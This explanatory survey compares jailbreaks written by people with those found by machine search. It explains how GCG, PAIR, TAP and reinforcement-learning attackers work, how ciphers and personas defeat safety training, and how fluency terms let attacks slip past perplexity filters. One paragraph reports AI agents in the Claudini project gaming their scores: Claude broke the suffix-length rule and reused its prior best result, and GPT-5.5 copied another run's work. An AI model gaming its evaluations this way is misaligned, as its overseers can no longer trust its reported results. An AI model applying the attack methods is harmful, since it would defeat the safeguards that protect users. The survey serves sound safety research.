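# Whether people and machine search find the same kinds of language-model jailbreaks

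## What jailbreaks are and what it would mean for two to be of the same kind

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give an answer its developer trained or configured it to refuse. People have written jailbreaks by hand since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, using invented characters, pretexts, ciphers and long conversations. Since 2023, researchers have also used search algorithms that propose attack strings, score them and keep the best. Some of the resulting strings look like noise. If people and algorithms find different weaknesses, a safeguard built from examples of one sort may do little against the other.

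### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. It builds a reply one token at a time, at each step using the tokens so far to assign every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A chat product inserts the user's text into a template, and the user controls only that text. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) usually come before it, and special tokens after it mark the start of the model's turn.

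Pretraining on internet text teaches a language model to continue almost any text, including objectionable text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and to decline some of them. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare answers, a second model learns their preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Refusal learned this way is a tendency that a change of format can weaken. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, removed the marker tokens that follow the user's text in three open models of 2023 and 2024. Refusals of plainly harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B, and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B.

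Many developers also put separate classifiers around the model, one to screen the input and another to screen the output, and either can block the exchange. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, tested three such safeguards against hand-written jailbreaks and found that the best lowered the success rate by only 9.1 percentage points. Defences have changed a good deal since, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, still got past 12 more recent defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, pointed out that a filter cannot flag an encoded message that the model can decode but the filter cannot.

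### What counts as a successful attack

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a prompt that asks for something the model was trained to avoid, by submitting a modified version of that prompt. In a prompt injection, someone instead plants text in material the model reads, such as an email, and the text makes the model act against its user, for instance by leaking private data. Nasr and colleagues make the same distinction. Older papers use the terms more loosely, and Shen and colleagues list "prompt injection" among the techniques found inside jailbreaks.

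The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack works according to a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model, and the choice can change the rate a lot. Wei and colleagues read the outputs themselves and sorted them into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. When they put requests to GPT-4 in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, the model refused 22% of them, answered 16% and gave unclear output for the other 62%. A judge that only looks for stock refusal phrases, a common and simple method, could have counted much of that 62% as success. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used a classifier that grades the harmful quality of each answer from 0 to 1. They counted 0.65 and above as a success, 0.35 and below as a failure,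 and the rest as borderline.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, counted an attack on Google's PaLM-2 as successful if any of eight sampled answers complied. That success rate cannot be compared directly with one based on a single answer.

Universality describes how many different requests one attack works on. An attack transfers when it is found on one model, the source, and also succeeds on another, the target. Usage varies here too. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "transfer" both for success across requests on one model and for success across models.

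Attackers differ in how much of the model they can see. Those with white-box access have the model's parameters and internal states, so they can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would alter the output. Those with black-box access can only send text and read the output, sometimes with the model's probabilities. A person at a chat window sees only the reply. An algorithm that needs gradients cannot run on a closed commercial model, so it has to search on an open model and rely on the jailbreaks it finds transferring to the closed one.

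### From triggers to personas to suffixes

Machine search for adversarial text predates ChatGPT. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen prediction when added to any text. Their algorithm started with a repeated filler word and used gradients to choose replacement tokens. Placing three unrelated words before favourable film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Other triggers were easier to explain. In a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single negation word made the model label 99.43% of correct inferences as contradictions, and that word was associated with contradictions in the training data. The triggers for the text generator GPT-2 were gibberish. The search method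 carried over to jailbreaks, as did the puzzle of why only some of its output made sense, although these triggers were not jailbreaks themselves because the models had not been trained to refuse requests.

People developed hand-written jailbreaks separately, on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites. The best known is the DAN prompt, short for "Do Anything Now", which tells the model to play a character who is free of the usual rules. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 803 user accounts between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts from the same sources. Five of them reached a success rate of 0.95 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI's November 2023 update reduced the success rate of about 71% of the prompts to below 0.1. Rewording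 a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts then raised their success rate from 0.477 to 0.857, so the update had blocked particular wordings more than the ideas behind them.

The two traditions came together in July 2023, when Zou and colleagues presented Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Until then, automatic attacks had done poorly against chat models with safety training. GCG uses a model's gradients to choose token swaps in an adversarial suffix, a string appended to a request to stop the model refusing it. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. It worked for 98% of them on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, both small open models. Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial ones, though very unevenly. At least one of a small set worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 and for 2.1% on Claude 2. Those models have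 long been superseded, but research on suffixes continues. *SALSA* (2026) treats suffixes as samples from a learned distribution and examines whether effective jailbreaks depend on the request or share a more general structure.

GCG took its objective from hand-written jailbreaks. People had already noticed that a model that starts its reply by agreeing tends to go on and answer, so the algorithm searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to start that way. GCG and hand-written jailbreaks could share this objective and still exploit different weaknesses, so establishing that they exploit the same one requires some account of why safety training fails.

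### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The most widely used account is the one in *Jailbroken*, which traces jailbreaks to two faults in the way developers train models.

Competing objectives arise because a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can set these against each other. In the paper's mild example, GPT-4 refuses to answer a question about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The attacker then adds an instruction to begin the reply with a cheerful sentence of acceptance. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal would be very unlikely text after such an opening. GPT-4 answered 22% of a set of harmful requests when told to begin this way and 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting, which suggests that the attack works because of the opening's content.

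Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training. An attacker can write the same stop-sign question in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Large models learn Base64 from the internet and can follow instructions in it, but safety training probably contains few examples of refusing them. Base64 requests with encoded replies worked on 34% of the set for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude v1.3. The attack requires a model capable enough to understand the encoded request, which the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to do, and it worked on only 3% of the set for that model.

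Jailbreaks found by people are fairly easy to sort. Personas and pretexts such as "for educational purposes" exploit competing objectives. The DAN prompt, for example, combines dense instructions about a character with a fixed opening for the reply. Ciphers, translation and odd output formats exploit mismatched generalization.

Machine attacks are harder to classify. None of the 30 methods that Wei and colleagues tested was an optimised suffix, so applying their scheme to GCG is an extrapolation. GCG could be a case of competing objectives, because it optimises for the same sort of agreeable opening that a person would request in words. It could also be a case of mismatched generalization, because its jumbled tokens are about as far from the usual contents of safety training as Base64 is. The suffixes also appear to do more than elicit an agreeable opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied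 the first words of agreement themselves, many GCG suffixes still raised the success rate.

The scheme has limits even for sorting attacks devised by people. The strongest single attack in *Jailbroken* combined techniques from both categories, so it does not belong under either alone. It worked on 94% of the requests for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude v1.3. The scheme was also a hypothesis about closed models, and *Jailbroken* could confirm it only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for safeguard failure are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) set out to test mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model withstands one at a time. The two failure modes are therefore best treated as candidate explanations,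 and two attacks that fit the same one may still differ in most other respects.

### Three ways of being the same

"The same kind" can mean that the attacks look alike, that they act on the same process inside the model, or that each search can find the attacks the other finds. These are separate questions that require different evidence.

The appearance of a jailbreak's text is the easiest property to measure. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) calls a jailbreak "semantic" if it is fluent language, no less probable under a language model than ordinary text, and contains no short stretch of tokens whose removal would make it fail. A persona prompt would normally qualify. A request with a GCG suffix meets neither condition, because the suffix is improbable text and the jailbreak fails without it.

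Jailbreaks that look the same can work through different internal processes. Suppose that two attacks get one model to answer the same harmful request. The first rewords the request so plausibly that the model represents it as harmless, and no refusal forms. The second leaves the model's representation of harm in place but suppresses the refusal that would normally follow. Both transcripts show an answer without a refusal, and both attacks might well produce the same drop along the refusal direction (a direction in the model's internal activations along which refused and answered requests differ). Yet the first attack exploits a mistake about what the user is asking for, while the second exploits a break between detecting harm and acting on it.

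Zhao and colleagues found that their three models encode harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's text and refusal mainly at the end of the template, and that certain jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the harm signal largely persists. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge strongly in some layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and hypothesizes that certain successful jailbreaks exploit this gap. A defensive monitor that reads the harm signal could catch an attack that only suppresses refusal, but would miss one that disguises the request. Any claim that two attacks share a mechanism therefore has to specify the stage at which they share it.

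Reach, the range of attacks a search could produce, describes the search more than the attacks. A search can fail to return a type of attack because the model is not vulnerable to it or because the search could never have produced it. In the main experiments of Zou and colleagues, GCG adjusted 20 tokens, while the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens. That search could not have written one of those prompts, whatever the model's weaknesses. A person revising prose by trial and error is also very unlikely to hit on a particular string of 20 jumbled tokens. What each search found is therefore weak evidence about the model's vulnerabilities unless one also knows what the search could have tried.

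### Who searched, and how the result reads

The table lists who or what searched for a jailbreak separately from whether its text is readable. Much writing on jailbreaks instead treats "human" and "readable" as one property and "machine" and "gibberish" as another. For example, *Breaking the Assumptions* names both GCG and PAIR at the head of a panel of "token-level" jailbreaks, although PAIR uses one language model to write and revise ordinary prose that attacks another.

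| | Readable | Unreadable at sight |
|---|---|---|
| **Person** | Persona prompts, fictional pretexts, appeals to research or education | Requests in Base64, Morse code or a letter-shift cipher |
| **Machine search** | Pretexts and false procedures that a language model writes and an algorithm selects | Adversarial suffixes from token-level search |

There are examples in all four cells. Readable attacks written by people are the familiar kind, and ordinary users can be recruited to write them. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a study of 92 people with varied expertise, then describes a prototype that automated what the researchers had learned from them.

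Skilled people were still writing jailbreaks that nobody can read at sight after 2023. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) working against deployed safeguards. The researchers chose the set for breadth, so the proportion is not a reliable estimate of how common ciphers are in general use.

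Machines have also been producing readable attacks for some years. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes machine-generated triggers that fooled classifiers and looked natural to human readers. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, a language model trained by reinforcement learning wrote a request, presented as research for a spy thriller, that could pass for a Reddit user's. They regard gradient-based attacks as still unreliable and generally recommend searching in ordinary text instead, so this cell may well gain examples faster than the one for suffixes.

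The line between jailbreaks written by people and those found by algorithms is not sharp. One of the suffixes that Zou and colleagues found by algorithm contained a readable instruction about how to begin the reply, close to what people had been writing by hand, though others had much less structure. People and algorithms also work together. When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers reworded the requests, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

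"Unreadable" also covers both encoded requests and suffixes, which are rather different. An encoded request has a plain meaning that anyone with the key can recover, and the model has to recover it for the attack to work, whereas a suffix has no underlying plaintext. The most obvious comparison, between a persona prompt and a GCG suffix, changes both the searcher and the style of text, so either could explain a difference between the two. To separate these effects, researchers need to compare attacks within a single row or column of the table, such as human prose and machine-written prose on the same requests and the same model.

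## How machine search builds an attack

Machine searches for jailbreaks repeat the same cycle, whatever kind of text they produce. Nasr and colleagues divide it into four steps: the algorithm proposes candidate attacks, scores them against the target model, selects the best, and updates its starting point for the next round. A person revising a prompt follows the same steps, with fewer candidates and a vaguer score. The attacks a search finds depend mostly on where its candidates come from and what its score measures.

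The attacker's access to the model restricts both. The table below groups the algorithms by strategy, largely following *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), an open-source toolkit for this kind of search.

| Family | Access to the target | Feedback | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search | Parameters | Loss on a target reply, plus gradients that suggest swaps | Short suffix that looks like noise |
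| Continuous relaxation | Parameters | Gradients for blends of tokens, which the algorithm later rounds to real tokens | Short suffix that looks like noise |
| Random and evolutionary search | Queries, often with output probabilities | Loss or judge's score for each candidate | Noise, or prose if a language model proposes the changes |
| Attacker language model | Queries with text replies | The target's reply and a judge's score | Readable prose |
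| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Queries that yield a score | Reward that changes the attacker's own parameters | Usually readable prose |

### The loss that GCG minimises

GCG measures how close its suffix, x, has come to making the model open its reply with a chosen target text. The measure is the token-forcing loss:

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt, x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on of the target text. For each token, the model computes the probability that it comes next, given the prompt, the suffix and the earlier target tokens. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole target. The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely.

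Zou and colleagues chose an agreeable opening that restates the request as the search's target. They rejected a complete harmful answer because most requests have many possible answers, and the search would have to match one of them word for word. They also rejected a single agreeable word, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would make that word likely without producing anything harmful. The loss measures only how likely the chosen opening is, so it is a stand-in for success. A model can produce the opening and then decline, or answer in full after a different opening.

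To find a suffix that works on many requests, the algorithm adds up the losses for all of them. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones.

### Why the gradient only draws up a shortlist

Lowering the loss is hard because tokens are discrete. Someone attacking an image classifier can brighten a pixel very slightly and follow the effect, but one token can't be changed slightly into another. GCG therefore treats the choice of token as if it were continuous. Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient of the loss with respect to these entries, which GCG uses to estimate how every possible swap at every position would change the loss. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats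 Depth*, write the estimated fall in loss from replacing the current token c with token v as −∇L · (e_v − e_c), where e_v and e_c are the tokens' one-hot vectors.

This estimate is reliable for a tiny step from c towards v, but a real swap goes all the way to v, and the loss may behave quite differently over that distance. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to pick promising swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of the resulting suffixes, computes the true loss of each and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss.

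A small example with invented numbers shows why the test is necessary. Suppose the suffix has two positions, each of which can hold *cup*, *hot*, *run* or *sky*, and the target is the harmless word "tea". The search starts from "sky sky", after which the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.05, so the loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.00. Six suffixes differ from "sky sky" by one token. The algorithm uses the gradient to estimate the loss of all six, then tests the two most promising at each position.

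| Suffix after the swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | True probability of "tea" | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot sky | 1.40 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| cup sky | 1.90 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| run sky | 3.30 | not tested | not tested |
| sky cup | 2.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| sky hot | 2.50 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| sky run | 3.10 | not tested | not tested |

The gradient ranks "hot sky" first, but that swap would have raised the loss. Of the four candidates tested, "sky cup" has the lowest loss, so the search continues from there with fresh gradients. In the next round it tests "hot cup", which raises the probability of "tea" to 0.60, for a loss of 0.51. The word "hot" helps next to "cup" even though it did harm next to "sky". Because the algorithm changes one token at a time, it can miss a pair of tokens that work well together if neither helps alone.

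The result happens to make sense, since hot cups often contain tea, but the loss doesn't measure whether the words make sense. If "run cup" had given "tea" a probability of 0.61, the search would have returned "run cup" instead.

### How little of the space GCG tests

The toy problem has only 16 possible suffixes, so a computer could try them all. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 strings of 20 tokens. Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps and tested 512 candidates at each step, for a total of 256,000 tests, or about one string in every 10^97.

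The gradient makes such a small budget useful. A 20-token suffix with that vocabulary has about 2.6 million possible single-token swaps. GCG uses the gradient to pick the 256 most promising replacements at each position, 5,120 in all, and draws its 512 candidates at random from those. In 2023 it found a working suffix for 99 of 100 individual requests on Vicuna-7B and 56 of 100 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Such a sparse search could hardly succeed so often if working suffixes were extremely rare, at least on those models.

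Small design decisions had large effects. AutoPrompt, an earlier algorithm that Zou and colleagues adapted to make GCG, picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. GCG made Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful sentence for 88% of the sentences tried, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

GCG also keeps only one candidate suffix at each step. Xiao and colleagues argue that the suffix with the lowest loss now may not lead to the best one later. They replaced one 500-step search with ten 30-step searches, then continued the four most promising for another 50 steps each, for the same total. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

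Xiao and colleagues also changed the rule for choosing among suffixes, so the wider search explains only part of that gain. GCG's average loss can keep falling as replies that already succeed become more likely, even while the hardest requests remain unsolved. The new rule gives extra weight to those requests. When they applied it at only one of the two points where the algorithm selects suffixes, the success rate was 55.0% for one point and 65.2% for the other.

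### Blends of tokens, random changes and evolution

Continuous relaxation goes further than GCG in treating tokens as continuous. The search moves freely through the numerical space in which the model represents tokens, and returns to real tokens along the way or at the end. Zou and colleagues found searching this space almost trivially easy, but the resulting points usually correspond to no text that a user could type. GBDA and PEZ, two early methods that convert the points back into tokens, elicited none of the exact sentences in a test where GCG elicited 88%. Later methods of this kind have done better, and some of the strongest recent algorithms build on one of them.

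Other searches use no gradients. Random search alters a suffix and keeps the change if the score improves. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines parts of the better ones and mutates the results. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes a genetic search for universal jailbreaks as a black-box counterpart of GCG. These methods can use the same loss when the model's output probabilities are available, and a judge's verdict when only its text is. Best-of-N, for example, randomly alters a prompt many times and uses a classifier to pick the most successful version.

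Without gradients, most of a search's proposals are blind guesses. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents design attack algorithms, first compared 33 existing methods on the neutral task of forcing a model to output random tokens within a fixed amount of computation. Averaged over five open models, the loss was 4.43 for GCG, which uses gradients, 10.51 for a genetic search, and 12.33 for a random search devised by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion.

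The comparison is deliberately unfair to the random search, because *Claudini* removed three parts of the original attack to isolate the optimizer. These were a hand-written template that held the request and instructions against refusing, starting strings already known to suit each model, and the use of GPT-4 as a judge to decide when to stop. The low ranking therefore does not show that the original attack was weak, but it suggests that much of the attack's strength came from the parts people had added to the random search.

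Evolutionary search can also produce readable text. In the version that Nasr and colleagues used, a language model suggests the mutations, so each candidate is rewritten prose. One resulting prompt injection presented the attacker's instructions as a routine access check that had to be completed before the user's task.

### Language models that write the attack

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a method in which a language model writes the attack prompts. PAIR gives this attacker model a description of the forbidden answer and asks for a prompt that will elicit that answer from the target model. The target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it does not, the attacker receives its own prompt, the reply and the verdict, writes a short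 assessment of what to improve, and tries again. Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target, while the attacker's conversation includes all its earlier attempts.

PAIR normally runs 30 such conversations in parallel, with at most three attempts in each. That limits it to 90 queries per request, compared with about 256,000 for GCG in the same study. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded for 88% of requests and GCG for 56%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were only 4% and 2%. The difference in computation is smaller than the query counts suggest, since each PAIR query produces a whole reply and the attacker and judge have to run as well. PAIR was still far faster, averaging 34 seconds per jailbreak on Vicuna compared with 1.8 hours for GCG.

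The choice of judge affects these percentages. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, an open classifier, because it had one of the lowest rates of false alarms. On 100 examples that three human experts also judged, it wrongly flagged 7% of the cases the majority considered harmless and missed 47% of those the majority considered jailbreaks. The true success rates of both methods may therefore have been higher.

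PAIR runs automatically, but people supply much of its starting material. Its instructions to the attacker come in three versions, built around role-play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority. Each version includes examples of adversarial prompts and explains why they might work. The role-play version alone found 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna. In a separate test, removing the examples cut the success rate from 93% to 76%, and Chao and colleagues noticed that the prompts became more direct and less inventive. Removing the written assessment of improvements cut the rate only to 87%.

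PAIR was most likely to find a jailbreak on the first or second attempt, and additional rounds helped less and less. Beyond 50 rounds, performance fell as the attacker got stuck repeating itself. For these targets, PAIR's success came more from the attacker's opening ideas than from learning from refusals. PAIR behaves more like many people each trying a familiar trick once or twice than like a long optimisation.

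*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's single chain of revisions into a tree. In each round of its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes several variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards those it judges unlikely to work before they reach the target, then scores the target's replies to the rest. The highest-scoring prompts survive to the next round. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded for 90% of a set of harmful requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded for 60% with an average of 37.7.

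Mehrotra and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, success fell from 84% to 48% when the attacker wrote only one variation per round. Without pruning, success stayed within 12 percentage points of the original rate, but the attack used nearly twice as many queries. As in the later work on GCG, trying more directions helped more than following one direction further. The target models are now several generations old. *Claudini* reports that newer methods of this kind place the attacker model in an agentic loop.

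### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

PAIR's attacker learns only within a conversation, and its parameters don't change. In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes a batch of candidate prompts, each prompt receives a reward based on how well it worked, and the training algorithm adjusts the attacker's parameters to make high-reward prompts more likely. Nasr and colleagues combined both kinds of learning by giving their attacker the scores of its earlier suggestions while also updating its parameters through training.

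The training algorithm needs gradients only for the attacker, so the target can remain a black box. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that training takes a lot of computation, but that a trained attacker can then write prompts for many requests without a new search for each. The reward influences the attacks as much as the loss does in GCG. Rewarding only success does not encourage variety once one approach works, so some researchers add a separate reward for diversity.

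The attacker usually writes prose because it starts as a language model and training changes it gradually. But the reward for success doesn't require readable text, so with enough training the attacker could in principle switch to odd strings if they worked better than prose.

### Why some searches return noise and others return prose

The proposer and the objective together determine the form of an attack. In GCG, the proposer can propose any token at any position, and the objective measures only the probability of the target reply. Only a tiny fraction of possible strings are meaningful, and the loss doesn't favor them. The search therefore chooses a swap that lowers the loss slightly over one that leaves it unchanged, even if it ruins the grammar. After hundreds of such swaps, the suffix looks like noise.

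Changing the objective changes the output even when the search still works on tokens. COLD-Attack, a continuous-relaxation method from 2024, adds one term to the target loss that favours fluent text and another that steers the model's replies away from typical refusal words. *Claudini* classes such terms as specific to jailbreaking and removes them for its comparison, so the algorithm optimises only the target loss. Whether a machine attack is readable can depend on a single term that a researcher chose to include.

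GCG's search can produce fragments of readable instructions by chance, because telling a model to begin its reply in a certain way is one means of making that beginning likely. Zou and colleagues reported anecdotally that such fragments seemed more common when they optimised a suffix on several requests and several models at once. A plausible reason is that accidental token combinations tend to be specific to one model or request, whereas an instruction means much the same across all of them.

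When a language model proposes the candidates, the search has the opposite bias. The model proposes the kind of text it would ordinarily write, which it learned from human writing, and very rarely proposes 20 unrelated tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider this a limit of the whole approach, because the search can't find anything the proposing model wouldn't write. Safety training can narrow the search further. PAIR succeeded for 88% of requests with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with the much smaller Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training held it back.

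### When AI agents design the algorithm

In PAIR and TAP a language model writes the attack, while *Claudini* uses AI agents to write the algorithm that searches for the attack. The resulting prompts are therefore still suffixes from token-level search. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The researchers gave it the code and results of the 33 earlier methods, and a script that scored any new method under a fixed compute budget. In each round the agent read the results so far, wrote a new optimizer, ran it and studied the outcome.

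The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. A successful suffix made it label a harmful query as safe. This only bypasses the filter, so an attacker would still have to jailbreak the model behind it. The agent developed its methods on one query, and the researchers evaluated them on 40 others. The best earlier method, I-GCG, which builds on GCG, succeeded on 48% of these. The best methods from two independent agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

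Each run had 100 iterations, and the reported figure is for the most successful method, so selection may have inflated it somewhat. The difference, 32 successes out of 40 against 19, is still large for a test of this size. The agents' methods also worked on a task they were not designed for. Algorithms developed by forcing random tokens on three small open models achieved 100% success in a prompt-injection test on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best earlier method reached 82%, even with its settings tuned automatically.

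Most of these gains came from combining known parts and adjusting their settings. The best method from the first run joined two published variants of GCG. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) introduced one of them, which replaces the gradient at each step with a running average over recent steps, so that a single unusual gradient has less effect on the shortlist. The best method from the second run combined another published variant with iterated local search, a textbook technique that changes a few tokens when progress stalls and then searches again. *Claudini* found few really new ideas, and most of those were ways to escape dead ends.

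To test how much the agents relied on earlier work, the researchers took away the library and left only GCG. They used the random-token task, which measures loss rather than the rate of successful jailbreaks. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with GCG alone. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. The agents could still look up earlier work in the GCG-only test because they had internet access, and Opus 4.6 found another published improvement to GCG that way.

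The test measures how useful a curated library is, and it cannot show what an agent would invent with no human work to draw on. Even without the library, Opus 4.6 did better than the 3.78 that the strongest earlier method reached with its default settings. Evidently, anyone who patiently tuned and combined the existing methods could have made considerable gains, and agents can easily do that work.

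The agents also needed supervision. Late in one run, Claude began lowering its score by exceeding the permitted suffix length, trying many random seeds and starting from its previous best suffix. These tricks did not help on the held-out queries. GPT-5.5 began copying from a Claude run on the same computers, and the researchers had to stop it and restore an earlier state.

### How much of machine search is human

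"Machine search" covers methods that depend on human thought to very different degrees. In GCG, people chose the objective and designed the procedure but did not choose the tokens. In PAIR, people also named the strategies and wrote examples of them, and the attacker model had learned from human writing in general. *Claudini* automates part of designing the procedure, but it keeps GCG's objective and mostly uses components that researchers had already published.

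When PAIR produces role-play, it is following its instructions, so the result is not independent evidence that people and machines find the same weaknesses. Its 76% success rate without examples shows that it did not depend on copying them, but its instructions still named the strategies and the attacker model had still been trained on human text. The readable fragments in GCG's suffixes are better evidence of convergence, because the search started from meaningless filler and did not favour readable text. Even these fragments are not fully independent, since GCG's optimisation target came from the same human trick that they resemble.

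*Claudini* also includes a random-token task on which human and machine search clearly differ. The algorithm had to make a model output a given sequence of 10 tokens, using an input of 15 tokens. A person would probably think of asking the model to repeat the sequence, and the input was long enough for that. Only GPT-5.5 found this solution, by placing the target in the starting input, and the researchers excluded it as a shortcut. The other agents tried scores of optimizers without finding it. A token-level search can therefore miss a simple, readable solution within its search space because no series of small improvements in the loss leads there.

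## How natural the attack strings are

A token-level search returns gibberish when nothing in its objective favours readable text. The attacks could depend on the gibberish, or it could be a side effect of searching without constraints. If a search constrained to readable text finds attacks that work about as well, the unreadability of the early suffixes is poor evidence that machines exploit a different weakness from people. Testing this requires a measure of naturalness, and most researchers use perplexity.

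### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

P is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a text has a perplexity of 10, predicting each token is, on average, as hard as choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

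The simplest useful language model uses only bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens, and estimates how often the second token follows the first. Suppose a phrase contains three bigrams with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2. Their product is 0.001, the inverse of that is 1,000, and the phrase's perplexity is the cube root of 1,000, which is 10. If each bigram had a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would be a million. Jumbled tokens have perplexities this high because most of their bigrams hardly ever occur in ordinary text.

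Because perplexity is an average, a short stretch of noise can go undetected in a long prompt. Adding 20 tokens with a perplexity of a million to 480 tokens with a perplexity of 10 raises the overall perplexity only to about 16. Some filters therefore slide a short window along the prompt and score the tokens inside it at each step.

### What a perplexity filter blocks

A perplexity filter blocks any message whose perplexity is above a threshold before it reaches the chat model. Alon and Kamfonas tested this defence in 2023. *Breaking the Assumptions* recounts that nearly 90% of the GCG strings they measured had a perplexity above 1,000. A threshold alone also blocked legitimate messages, so they added a classifier that takes message length into account.

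Readable jailbreaks easily pass a perplexity filter. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested six defences on open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 records. This result was likely because the test focused on fluent jailbreaks, but it confirms that the filter reacts to unusual wording, not to what a message asks for.

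Text with low perplexity doesn't always make sense. Repetitive text is easy to predict, and *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that repetition could make malicious text score as more fluent than clean text. *GhostPrompt* (2026) reports that, in tests on models that accept images and text, a filter still flagged almost all prompts with optimised suffixes. But repetition weakened that filter too, and the filter blocked so many legitimate prompts that the paper calls its false-positive rate unacceptable.

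### Adding fluency to the search

Attackers responded to these filters by making naturalness part of the search. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) extended GCG with a penalty on the prompt's perplexity and favoured replacement tokens that were likely under the target model. This lowered perplexity but did not make the prompts readable. The search often repeated one token dozens of times or found odd strings that were probable under the target model. One such prompt was nonsense despite a perplexity of only 17.6.

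Thompson and Sklar then averaged the perplexity over several models and penalised repetition. They also allowed longer prompts and let the search insert and delete tokens. They changed its main objective from forcing an agreeable opening, as GCG does, to making the target imitate a copy of itself that they had fine-tuned to comply. With GPT-4o as the judge, the attacks succeeded on more than 93% of requests for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, with a perplexity below 33. A single prompt reused across requests worked on 88% to 90% of unseen requests on three small models, but its perplexity was 118.

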